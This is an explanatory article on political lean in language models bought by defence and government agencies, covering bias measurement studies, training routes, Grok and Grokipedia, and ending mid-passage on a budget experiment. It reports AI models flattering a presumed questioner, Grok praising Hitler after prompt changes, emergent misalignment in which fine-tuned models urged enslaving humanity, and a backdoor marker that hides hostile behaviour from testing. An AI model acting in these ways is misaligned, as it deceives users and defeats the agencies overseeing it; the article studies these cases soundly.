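# Should AI for defence and government have a political outlook?

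## Language models in government and what counts as an ideological tilt

Governments and armed forces use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, to draft documents, summarise evidence, answer questions from the public and help with planning. Some of this work involves issues on which parties, countries or military strategists disagree. A model that leans to one side can change what an official reads and signs without anyone choosing that change. Whether a government should want a model with no lean or one that shares its own outlook is now a practical question of procurement and law. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a lean.

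### How a model comes by its values

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time, that reads like an answer. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, described such output as "convincing but not always correct".

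The values in those answers come from several places. The training text carries the opinions and blind spots of the people who wrote it. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples to change how it behaves. Much of this training rewards answers that human raters prefer or that follow written guidelines, so someone has to decide what a good answer about abortion or a disputed border looks like. Whoever deploys the model can also add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user often cannot see. The system prompt for GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, tells the model to use only government web content and to ignore its previous training data, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No model can literally ignore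 its training data, which is what lets it write English, but the instruction narrows what it draws on.

Most models come out of this process with a default lean, the political leaning a model shows when nobody has asked it for one, whether or not its developer intended it. Brookings, in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, judged that the way developers train these models makes it impossible to eliminate political bias entirely. The Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. They also found that a small change to the prompt moved many models to a more neutral stance that more users trusted, so whoever writes the instructions controls part of the lean. The lean can also change without the customer doing anything. Albon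 (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that when xAI won a Pentagon contract in July 2025, its chatbot Grok was under scrutiny because an update had led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments.

### What governments use the models for

GenAI.mil is the main AI portal of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. All three are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information.

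Use of the portal has grown fast. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the administration took office. He said 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had since used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another senior official. If the two numbers count the same thing, they can't both be right. Mazol's was probably out of date, since it had already appeared in the department's announcements of 31 August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

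Most of the work is routine. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil, its version of OpenAI's product, supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians might use it to draft transportation requirements, or that Northern Command might use it to plan disaster response with civilian agencies. Drafting transportation requirements leaves little room for partisan slant. Summarising policy and guidance documents, which Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* lists among the intended uses, leaves more. So does writing reports to Congress, and Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have boasted of using AI for this. Some managers require staff to use AI. One official told Vincent (2026), for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off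 Anthropic by October*, that nobody on the team may submit work without running it through AI at least once.

Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the portal's models for combat, but other agreements come closer to that use. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* (May 2026) named eight firms that would put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. One stated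 aim was to "augment warfighter decision-making". Commercial models also run inside Maven, Palantir's military software system, where the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's Claude with rival models after a dispute over contractual limits.

Uses of this kind are called decision support, because a model informs or recommends a decision that an official or commander formally makes. That person may still have limited control over the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that AI in command systems increasingly determines which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach the commander. Their essay contains no measurements, but the mechanism is easy to follow, since a commander can choose freely among four options without having decided which four to consider.

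Civilian systems are easier to inspect. The UK's Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat in the government's mobile app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The chatbot began on the technology behind ChatGPT and now runs on Claude, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). It uses retrieval-augmented generation (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The system first searches some 80,000 pages of official guidance for passages relevant to the question, and the model then writes a reply from them. People ask it mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. It is designed not to give advice.

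From December 2024 to March 2025, the UK's Department for Business and Trade tested a language model tool it had built in-house for officials. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates that trial. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments* cites a study by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT as evidence that ministers also use chatbots to structure their ideas.

### What an ideological tilt is

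A model has an ideological tilt if its outputs systematically favour one side of a contested political question more than the evidence, the law or its assigned task requires.

"Systematic" means that the lean recurs. The same model words its answer differently each time, so one lopsided paragraph may be chance. To find a pattern, testers often use mirrored prompts, which are two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for a speech defending a tax cut and one for a speech defending a tax rise. "Outputs" means the text, ranking or recommendation that reaches the official. A tilt counts even if the developer did not intend it. It can appear in the order of the options, in the adjectives, or in which of two objections gets a reply, even when the output states no opinion.

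A contested political question is one that organised political sides answer differently. This definition is deliberately broad and includes some questions of fact. Evidence, law and the assigned task can each justify an output that favours one side, so only favour beyond what they justify counts as tilt. Someone must therefore judge what the evidence requires, which may itself be in dispute.

There are other definitions of political bias, but none is generally accepted. OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT "shouldn’t have political bias in any direction", and its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out an operational definition. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias, and Brookings reports the same of neutrality. Hall and colleagues measure what users perceive. Perception is good evidence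 about trust, but it would be a poor definition of bias. A true statement or a correct reading of a statute would count as slanted if most users disliked it. User ratings would also miss any lean that the users share.

A model's default political lean does not always tilt its work. A model may favour one party's answers on a political quiz and still summarise procurement rules without showing that preference. An agency could also instruct a model with no noticeable lean to slant every briefing.

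### What a tilt is not

Inaccuracy is the easiest thing to mistake for an ideological tilt. In tests, GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and many of the remaining failures were answers that covered only part of a question. An incomplete answer about childcare forms is a fault, but it doesn't favour any party. Errors become evidence of a tilt when they mostly favour one side. A text can also tilt when every sentence in it is accurate. For example, a briefing on rent control is tilted if it reports five true findings against the policy and leaves out equally good findings for it.

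A model that applies a law does not show an ideological tilt by doing so, even if one party passed the law over the other's objections. If parliament has passed an equality act, for example, any official must apply it until parliament repeals it. But statutes leave gaps, and a model can show a tilt in how it fills them. If an act gives a minister discretion over deportations, a model that always presents the strictest use of that discretion as normal goes further than the act does, as does a model that always presents the most lenient use as normal.

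Models also differ because they are used for different jobs. A tool for army logisticians should discuss ammunition without moral commentary, while a tool for a health service might add a warning when answering a question about the chemicals in ammunition. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", which doesn't imply a view on taxation or on whom to fight. Anyone who holds that a military model needs a political outlook has to show that military work requires one.

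A usage policy is a supplier's set of contractual rules on what its model may be used for, not what the model is trained to do. OpenAI said that its Pentagon contract would respect guardrails, including no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Such a rule binds the customer but does not by itself change what the model writes. Some people still call the policy political. The distinction is less clear when a supplier also trains the model to decline whatever the policy forbids, because the limit then appears in the outputs.

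A model that carries out an elected government's policy on instruction is doing what a civil servant does. Non-partisan officials in many countries work to a standard of role neutrality, which means they serve whichever lawful government is in office with equal competence. An official who drafts a bill to restrict immigration this year, and a bill to expand it after the next election, reveals no ideology by doing so. But if the second bill is noticeably worse than the first, that could be a sign of an ideological tilt.

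### Four hard cases

If an environment ministry's model writes in a briefing that human activity has caused most of the recent warming of the climate, the sentence is not a tilt, even if a party in parliament disputes it, because the evidence requires it. The same applies to findings that embarrass the other side, such as that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. If the model states one of these findings flatly and adds qualifications to the other that the science does not call for, it shows a tilt, even though neither statement is false. It is also a tilt to present a remedy as if it followed from the finding alone. Evidence about warming does not by itself settle the choice between a carbon tax, nuclear subsidies and adaptation, since that also depends on what people value. The definition is less helpful where researchers themselves disagree, as economists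 do over how minimum wages affect employment. In such cases the evidence requires the model to report the disagreement, and presenting one camp's estimate as settled is a tilt.

A benefits assistant can tell claimants who is eligible for a payment, how much it is and how to apply without endorsing it, even if the opposition has promised to abolish it. Calling the payment a lifeline or a burden on taxpayers would be a tilt. A system like GOV.UK Chat takes its words from official guidance, so if ministers have written that guidance in loaded language, the assistant will repeat it, and the remedy is to rewrite the guidance. An assistant could also be slanted in which questions it answers. The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the unanswered 12% were concentrated on asylum support and rarely concerned farm payments, the assistant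 would be serving one group of citizens worse than another on a politically charged subject, even if its wording were neutral. The published figures do not break the rate down by topic.

A planning assistant that refuses to help with a lawful strike is a harder case. Suppose a military lawyer has cleared the strike, a staff officer asks for help with the timing, and the model declines because of its training or instructions. A single refusal doesn't establish a tilt, since a filter may have reacted to a word. If the model regularly declines such requests, whether that is a tilt depends on what the government bought. If the contract excludes targeting, the strike was outside the assigned task and the refusal only applies a usage policy. But when the contract covers targeting, neither law nor task explains the refusals, and a steady pattern of them does count as a tilt, because political sides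 differ on how readily a state should use force. The tilt is towards restraint, and would become partisan only if the model helped one administration with the kind of strike it had refused another.

A developer might reply that it trained the model to refuse because the model is too unreliable to plan attacks. That would be a good answer if true, because a tool should not perform a task it is unfit for, and testing the model's planning could settle whether it is true. The Pentagon, however, appears to have simply wanted fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract omits it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft, although a government lawyer had at first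 confirmed it as the executed version. Whatever the parties signed, a low refusal rate would not make a model neutral, because a model can answer every request and still lean politically in everything it writes. A model that often refuses can also be even-handed. Brookings found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes, and a blanket refusal of that sort favours nobody.

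When a minister's office tells a drafting assistant to argue the minister's case, the text should be one-sided, because the office has chosen the side and everyone who hears a ministerial speech knows whose speech it is. But if, after a change of government, the assistant's speeches for the new minister are flatter, contain less evidence, or are full of caveats that the predecessor's never had, the assistant has a tilt that no single speech would have shown. Whoever is in office, an invented statistic is still an error, and the law or civil service rules may forbid the use of official tools for party campaigning.

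The case is more awkward when a ministry writes into the system prompt that every analysis should support the government's programme, and an official who doesn't know this asks for a balanced list of options. The ministry has assigned one task and the official another. It seems best to define the task as the person relying on the output understands it, which makes a slanted list a tilt even though someone in authority ordered it. Reports to Congress come close to this kind of tilt, because legislators want an account of the facts and the department writing it usually has a case to make.

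### Partisan, national and strategic outlooks

Different kinds of political questions are contested by different parties. A partisan outlook concerns disputes between left and right within a country, over taxes, policing, abortion or immigration. Hall's users meant this kind when they called models left-leaning, and it dominates public argument in the United States. A national outlook is agreement with a state's official position where other states take a different one. A strategic outlook concerns the use of force, specifically how threatening a rival's ambiguous move looks and how soon to seriously consider a strike.

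A model can have one kind of ideological tilt and not another, and a test for one kind may miss the others. Britain, for example, governs the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims as the Malvinas. Britain's main parties agree that the islands are British, so a test that compares how a model treats Labour and the Conservatives would not detect that it treats British sovereignty as beyond dispute, though an Argentine diplomat would notice at once. When a British embassy uses the model to draft a note to Buenos Aires, following the official line is the assigned task and not a tilt. The same habit is a defect when an analyst uses the model to predict what Argentina will do next, because the forecast depends on taking the Argentine view seriously.

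Strategic outlook can vary independently of the other two. Two officers from the same country who vote for the same party can disagree sharply about whether to answer a naval incident with a protest or a missile. A model that scores as neutral between parties might still put the missile near the top of its list of options every time, or leave it off. Annett and Giordano recommend that military planners and wargamers account for how AI affects threat perception, the prominence of particular options and the tempo of decisions, because these bear directly on escalation. Questions about tax policy would not measure any of these effects.

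The distinction also affects how much protection the Pentagon gets from buying models from several suppliers, which it has partly done for other reasons. The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, presented the three models on GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing their answers should expose a lean that belongs to one supplier. It will do less to expose a lean that the suppliers share, and models that American companies build largely from English-language text may well share assumptions about foreign governments even where they differ on domestic politics. An analyst who asks all three the same question about a rival's intentions and gets the same answer may mistake a shared assumption for independent confirmation.

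## How a political outlook gets into a model and what else changes with it

Rival companies' models can share a political lean because the companies build them in similar ways and from similar kinds of text. A political outlook can enter through the training text, ratings of the model's answers, written principles, fine-tuning, the system prompt, or the documents a model consults when it answers. Training changes a model's internal numbers, called weights, and the effect lasts until someone trains the model again. System prompts and consulted documents act only while they are in place, and they are the parts a purchasing agency can most easily read and change.

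### What developers decide

Developers choose the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron and colleagues studied three families of open models whose training data anyone can download. They took a random sample of documents, excluding code and mathematics, and used two other language models to classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents from pre-training, the long first stage, had a political leaning. Among these, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the smaller sets that one developer used for later training, there were 4.5 to 6.3. When tested on news articles, the classification method missed more left-leaning pieces than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

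The same researchers compared the stances in the text with the models' own stances on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the models' stances, though that is the obvious explanation. An agency can check whether a model got its stances this way only if the developer publishes its training data, and the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok do not.

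After pre-training, people or other models compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a separate program, called a reward model, to predict which answer these raters would prefer, and the main model then learns to produce answers that score well. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave three public reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Barmettler (2026) reviews earlier research in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* and says this kind of training probably makes models lean left, because it moves them towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income people.

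Faulborn and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared models before and after this later training. In all three open model families they tested, the earlier versions scored close to zero on political bias and the later ones sat further left, though none was extreme. This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that the match between text and stance already exists in most models before the later training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. It describes the later training as shallow and finds partisan patterns from the earlier stage still intact beneath it. A model could therefore learn both left-wing and right-wing patterns from its text but show little overall lean until the ratings favour one of them. Agencies rarely know who the raters were or what guidelines they followed,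 although a contract could require a supplier to disclose both.

Some developers replace part of the human rating with written principles. In a method that Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and a model also compares answers in place of human raters. The effect is as lasting as that of human ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave, so an agency can read what the developer intended, but it can't tell from the documents how a model applies them. How a model applies a principle against harmful answers, for example, depends a lot on what it has already learned about harm.

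### What customers can change

Anyone with a model's weights, or access to a developer's fine-tuning service, can train the model further. The researcher David Rozado found that moving a model to a chosen political position took only modest computing power and little data, according to Mind Matters (2024). A contractor adapting a model for a ministry could therefore shift its politics on purpose, or by choosing training examples carelessly. Because the weights are a very large file of numbers, the ministry could not see the change by looking at them. It would have to run the same tests on the model before and after the adaptation.

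A system prompt is much easier to change. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Hall and colleagues' study of perceived slant collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on answers from 24 models about 30 political topics. A small change to the prompt, an instruction to be neutral, reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans. An agency's supplier may also add standing instructions of its own, which the agency will not see unless the contract requires it.

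The documents a model retrieves are the most visible route, at least when the agency chooses them, as the British government does for GOV.UK Chat. They may influence political opinions less than expected. Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, which runs on Perplexity's technology. It cited only a few outlets, all conservative, but still came out on the left of both political quizzes. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the question, so the model probably relied on what it had learned in training. Official guidance that closely matched the questions would constrain it more.

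### How far recent models lean

Most studies of default lean give a model political statements and score its answers as they would a person's. Nearly every recent model scores on the left on these tests. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. All eight were economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) instead used role-play in 20 scenarios and scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between +19 and +39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero could be due to chance.

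A model's political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, partly on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43% when the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as far. In a separate test, when asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

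Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests of political lean partly measure flattery of a questioner presumed to be an academic. Their data fit that reading well, but the lean is still real, since many officials will also ask questions without stating their politics. The result also raises a problem for governments, because a model that adapts its analysis to a ministry's presumed politics would pass a test of its average lean and still give the ministry slanted analysis.

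Barmettler's own experiment is closer to what officials do. He gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire with 75 policy questions, and they agreed most with the parties of the left. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no. He excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the comparison because it refused 98% of the time. The other eight agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. On the questionnaire they had favoured the Social Democrats over the centrist Die Mitte by 4 percentage points, but on the referendums they favoured Die Mitte by 22. Part of the size of this shift comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no choice, as Barmettler points out, but the change of direction does not.

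By contrast, Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral's model on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A briefing tool with that tendency would favour the status quo whichever party proposed the change. Mistral's model also gave the same answer in all four national languages only half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

Tests of written answers give different results for the same company. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post experiment in which models answered more than two dozen political questions in at most 30 words each. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% and both sides in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Most major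 AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers were more often left-leaning than right-leaning.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the result, and Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way. Anthropic's objection has some force, because 30 words leave little room for two sides. Before the 2026 election, a Swedish team gave six models longer and more varied work, covering 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and producing about 148,000 texts. The team found no clear preference for any party, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). GPT stood out for mostly balanced texts, and Grok for departing from the others on migration, crime and gender. So OpenAI's models came out as the most slanted in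 the first test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. An agency would learn more by testing a model on the task it intends to give it than by looking up a general score.

A model's average political position can also hide its positions on particular issues. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on bills from the US Congress, Supreme Court cases and survey questions, and compared them with real legislators, judges and voters. Many models that looked moderate overall held strongly partisan positions that cancelled out, some to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. An immigration department buys a model for one of those issues, so the model's opposing positions on other issues don't balance its position on immigration.

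### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that successful training should produce a left lean. Developers commonly want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, he writes, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are progressive priorities. Developers' guidelines do not mention loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, and some prominent rejections of that consensus, such as climate change denial, are more common on the far right. He concludes that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who call this a bias are arguing against making models safe.

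The step about harm is the weakest. Hagendorff shows that developers have defined harm in a way that overlaps with progressive ethics, but they could have defined it differently. A conservative can also care about harm and count the harms of crime, family breakdown or abortion. Many disputes about tax or federalism are not about harm in the developers' sense. Hagendorff says that current work on training models does not consider the other values, but developers could fix that omission, so it cannot support a claim that the overlap is necessary.

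The step about honesty is stronger, and where it holds, the output does not count as an ideological tilt. But it applies only to questions that evidence can settle. Andrew Hall told Schaul that evidence can't settle most political questions, because people have to add their values to the facts. An honest model would also contradict the left on some subjects, such as the safety of genetically modified food. And if the lean were inevitable, it should be harder to reduce. Gemini gave both sides of nearly every question in the Post's test, and nobody has shown that this balance makes it less honest or more harmful than its competitors.

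Fulay and colleagues tested the link between truth and politics most directly. They trained new reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts. They removed the small amount of political content they found in the data. The new models still scored the left-leaning side of the paired political statements higher in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models usually leaned further left.

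Hagendorff cites this result and suggests that agreement with scientific consensus probably explains it. The results by topic only partly support him. Left-leaning statements did well on climate and energy, but they also did well on labour unions, where there is no scientific consensus. Right-leaning statements did better on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording that happens to correlate with both truth and political leaning could explain the lean. It could for one of the four datasets but not for the other three, and they leave the cause open. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have written better versions of one side's views. The experiment still shows that training on apparently neutral facts can shift a model's political preferences, so an agency that orders a more truthful model should retest its politics after the training.

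### Moving a model on purpose

A model's political outlook can shift much further when someone changes it deliberately. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models answer the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara, then repeated the test with a political label added to each description. On axes that run from −10 to 10, the label "right-authoritarian" moved the three largest models about 5 points to the right economically and about 7 points towards authoritarianism. The label "left-libertarian" moved them only 1 to 2 points left, from a starting point already on the left. The four smaller models were less predictable, and three of them moved to the economic right when labelled left-libertarian.

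The researchers also reworded the prompt without any label, which moved the large models' average position by less than one point. The deliberate shift is therefore far bigger than the effect of rewording, at least for large models on this questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues used milder cues and could not move their models across to the right. Cues that nobody intended as political can also change a model's answers. Löhr and colleagues found that asking a model the questions in another language often changed its answers more than telling it, in English, to answer as a speaker of that language.

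A persona set by a prompt disappears when the prompt is removed, whereas fine-tuning should last. The best-known political example is Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab. Brookings found it the most conservative of seven chatbots on both quizzes it used. But when Brookings asked each question three times, Arya answered 42.5% of them inconsistently, and it often garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Its conservatism also did not carry over to short written answers. When the Post tested those in 2026, Arya produced a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Gab may have changed the model in between, or some of Arya's conservatism may have come from a system prompt missing from the Post's test, because the Post reached every model through a developer connection and supplied its own system prompt.

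### Grok in July 2025, and Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI tried several times to move Grok away from what he regarded as liberal bias. Brookings describes one attempt from July 2025. When a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, it said misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered that the biggest threat was low fertility rates. Brookings attributes the shift to fine-tuning, but a change made overnight could just as well have been a new instruction.

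The better-known episode that month certainly involved instructions. On 6 July xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted messages on the social network X that praised Adolf Hitler and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism, and it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, suspended Grok's written replies on X and removed the line.

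On 12 July the company apologised and, in a fuller explanation, blamed other instructions, old ones that a software update had brought back for about 16 hours. They told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said it had traced the fault to these lines by experiment, that they had caused Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have declined to, and that the underlying model had not changed. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

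The Decoder instead blames deliberate neglect of safety guidelines and users who set out to provoke the chatbot. Both accounts could be true, because a model with firmer safety training might have resisted the same instructions. If xAI is right that the weights never changed, testing the model itself a week earlier would not have warned an agency of the problem. The agency would have needed to know whenever the instructions changed and to test again each time.

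In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On average, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia.

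Grokipedia's articles favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties. Politicians whose party was one standard deviation further right were rated about 0.22 points higher on a five-step scale, while Wikipedia's articles showed no significant difference. Support for gay and transgender equality was associated with slightly worse treatment in Grokipedia and slightly better treatment in Wikipedia. Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with 6% in Wikipedia's.

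The ratings are uncertain. Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and the researchers have not yet checked any of the ratings against those of human readers. The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but removing it from the prompt left 86% of a sample of ratings unchanged. The direction of the difference therefore seems fairly secure, but its size does not. A model that often gives left-leaning answers in chat produced an encyclopedia that favours the economic right, so testing the chatbot would not have revealed the encyclopedia's slant. Other models may pass that slant on, since journalists have found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia as a source.

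### Spillover from narrow training

Training a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and it chose leading Nazis when asked which historical figures to invite to dinner.

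In a control experiment, training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to learn from the original examples that the assistant deceives people who trust it, and to generalise from that character. Later studies support this explanation. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect, even in very small models, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. OpenAI researchers (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal patterns linked to toxic characters that became more active in the affected models. The researchers could largely reverse the damage by training on a few hundred good examples.

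In a follow-up, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact would identify him, but the model took on his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

None of these experiments trained a model on ordinary partisan opinions, so they do not show that a model tuned to favour lower or higher taxes would write worse code or deceive its users. If a model generalises from the character its training examples imply, the risk should depend on how those examples treat people. Examples that argue calmly for border controls imply a different character from examples that sneer at migrants, just as examples that defend a wealth tax differ from examples that wish the rich dead. Testing this prediction would require training copies of one model on matched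 left-wing, right-wing and non-political examples, then comparing the copies on unrelated work.

There is little evidence from political models themselves. Arya's garbled answers could be a side effect of its political training or just of careless training, and Brookings had no untuned copy to compare it with. A model's political lean also doesn't affect other tasks in an obvious way. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political slant. Left-leaning models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, though they might be expected to see them as right-wing. They correctly identified far-left articles 19% of the time and far-right ones only 2% of the time, which would be a serious fault in a tool for monitoring extremism.

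Spillover can also stay hidden during testing. In another of the 2025 experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a marker appeared in the request. The model also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, but only when the marker was present. An agency that received such a model from a contractor and did not know the marker could run all its usual tests and find nothing wrong.

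## Effects on civilian government decisions

A model's political lean matters to a government only if it affects decisions. Suppose a transport ministry asks a model for advice on charging drivers to enter city centres. The model first summarises 900 responses to a public consultation in ten points. Whether it keeps the shopkeepers' fear of losing trade or the figures on asthma changes the problem the minister sees. The model then drafts a memo listing options. If all three are charges at different prices, the middle one looks moderate, but it looks drastic if the list also includes better buses with no charge. Wording matters too, since "congestion charge" and "driving tax" can name the same policy. Later, a model may score towns' bids for money to run the scheme. Its lean can then affect the outcome without persuading anyone, because a bid that scores below the cutoff fails.

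An official who checks the model's work can correct a political slant at any of these points, but some are much easier to check than others. The official can spot a loaded word by reading the text, but to find a missing fact or option they have to go back to the 900 responses, which the model was supposed to save them from reading.

### Dividing a budget with a slanted adviser

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested how slanted advice affects decisions. The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with different hidden instructions added to each message. On the Political Compass Test, the two slanted versions leaned the way the researchers intended, and the neutral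 one refused to take a position on 76% of the questions. Participants were not told that a chatbot might be slanted.

In the task closest to government work, participants played a city mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each proposed a split, received the chatbot's comments, discussed them with it and submitted a final split. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

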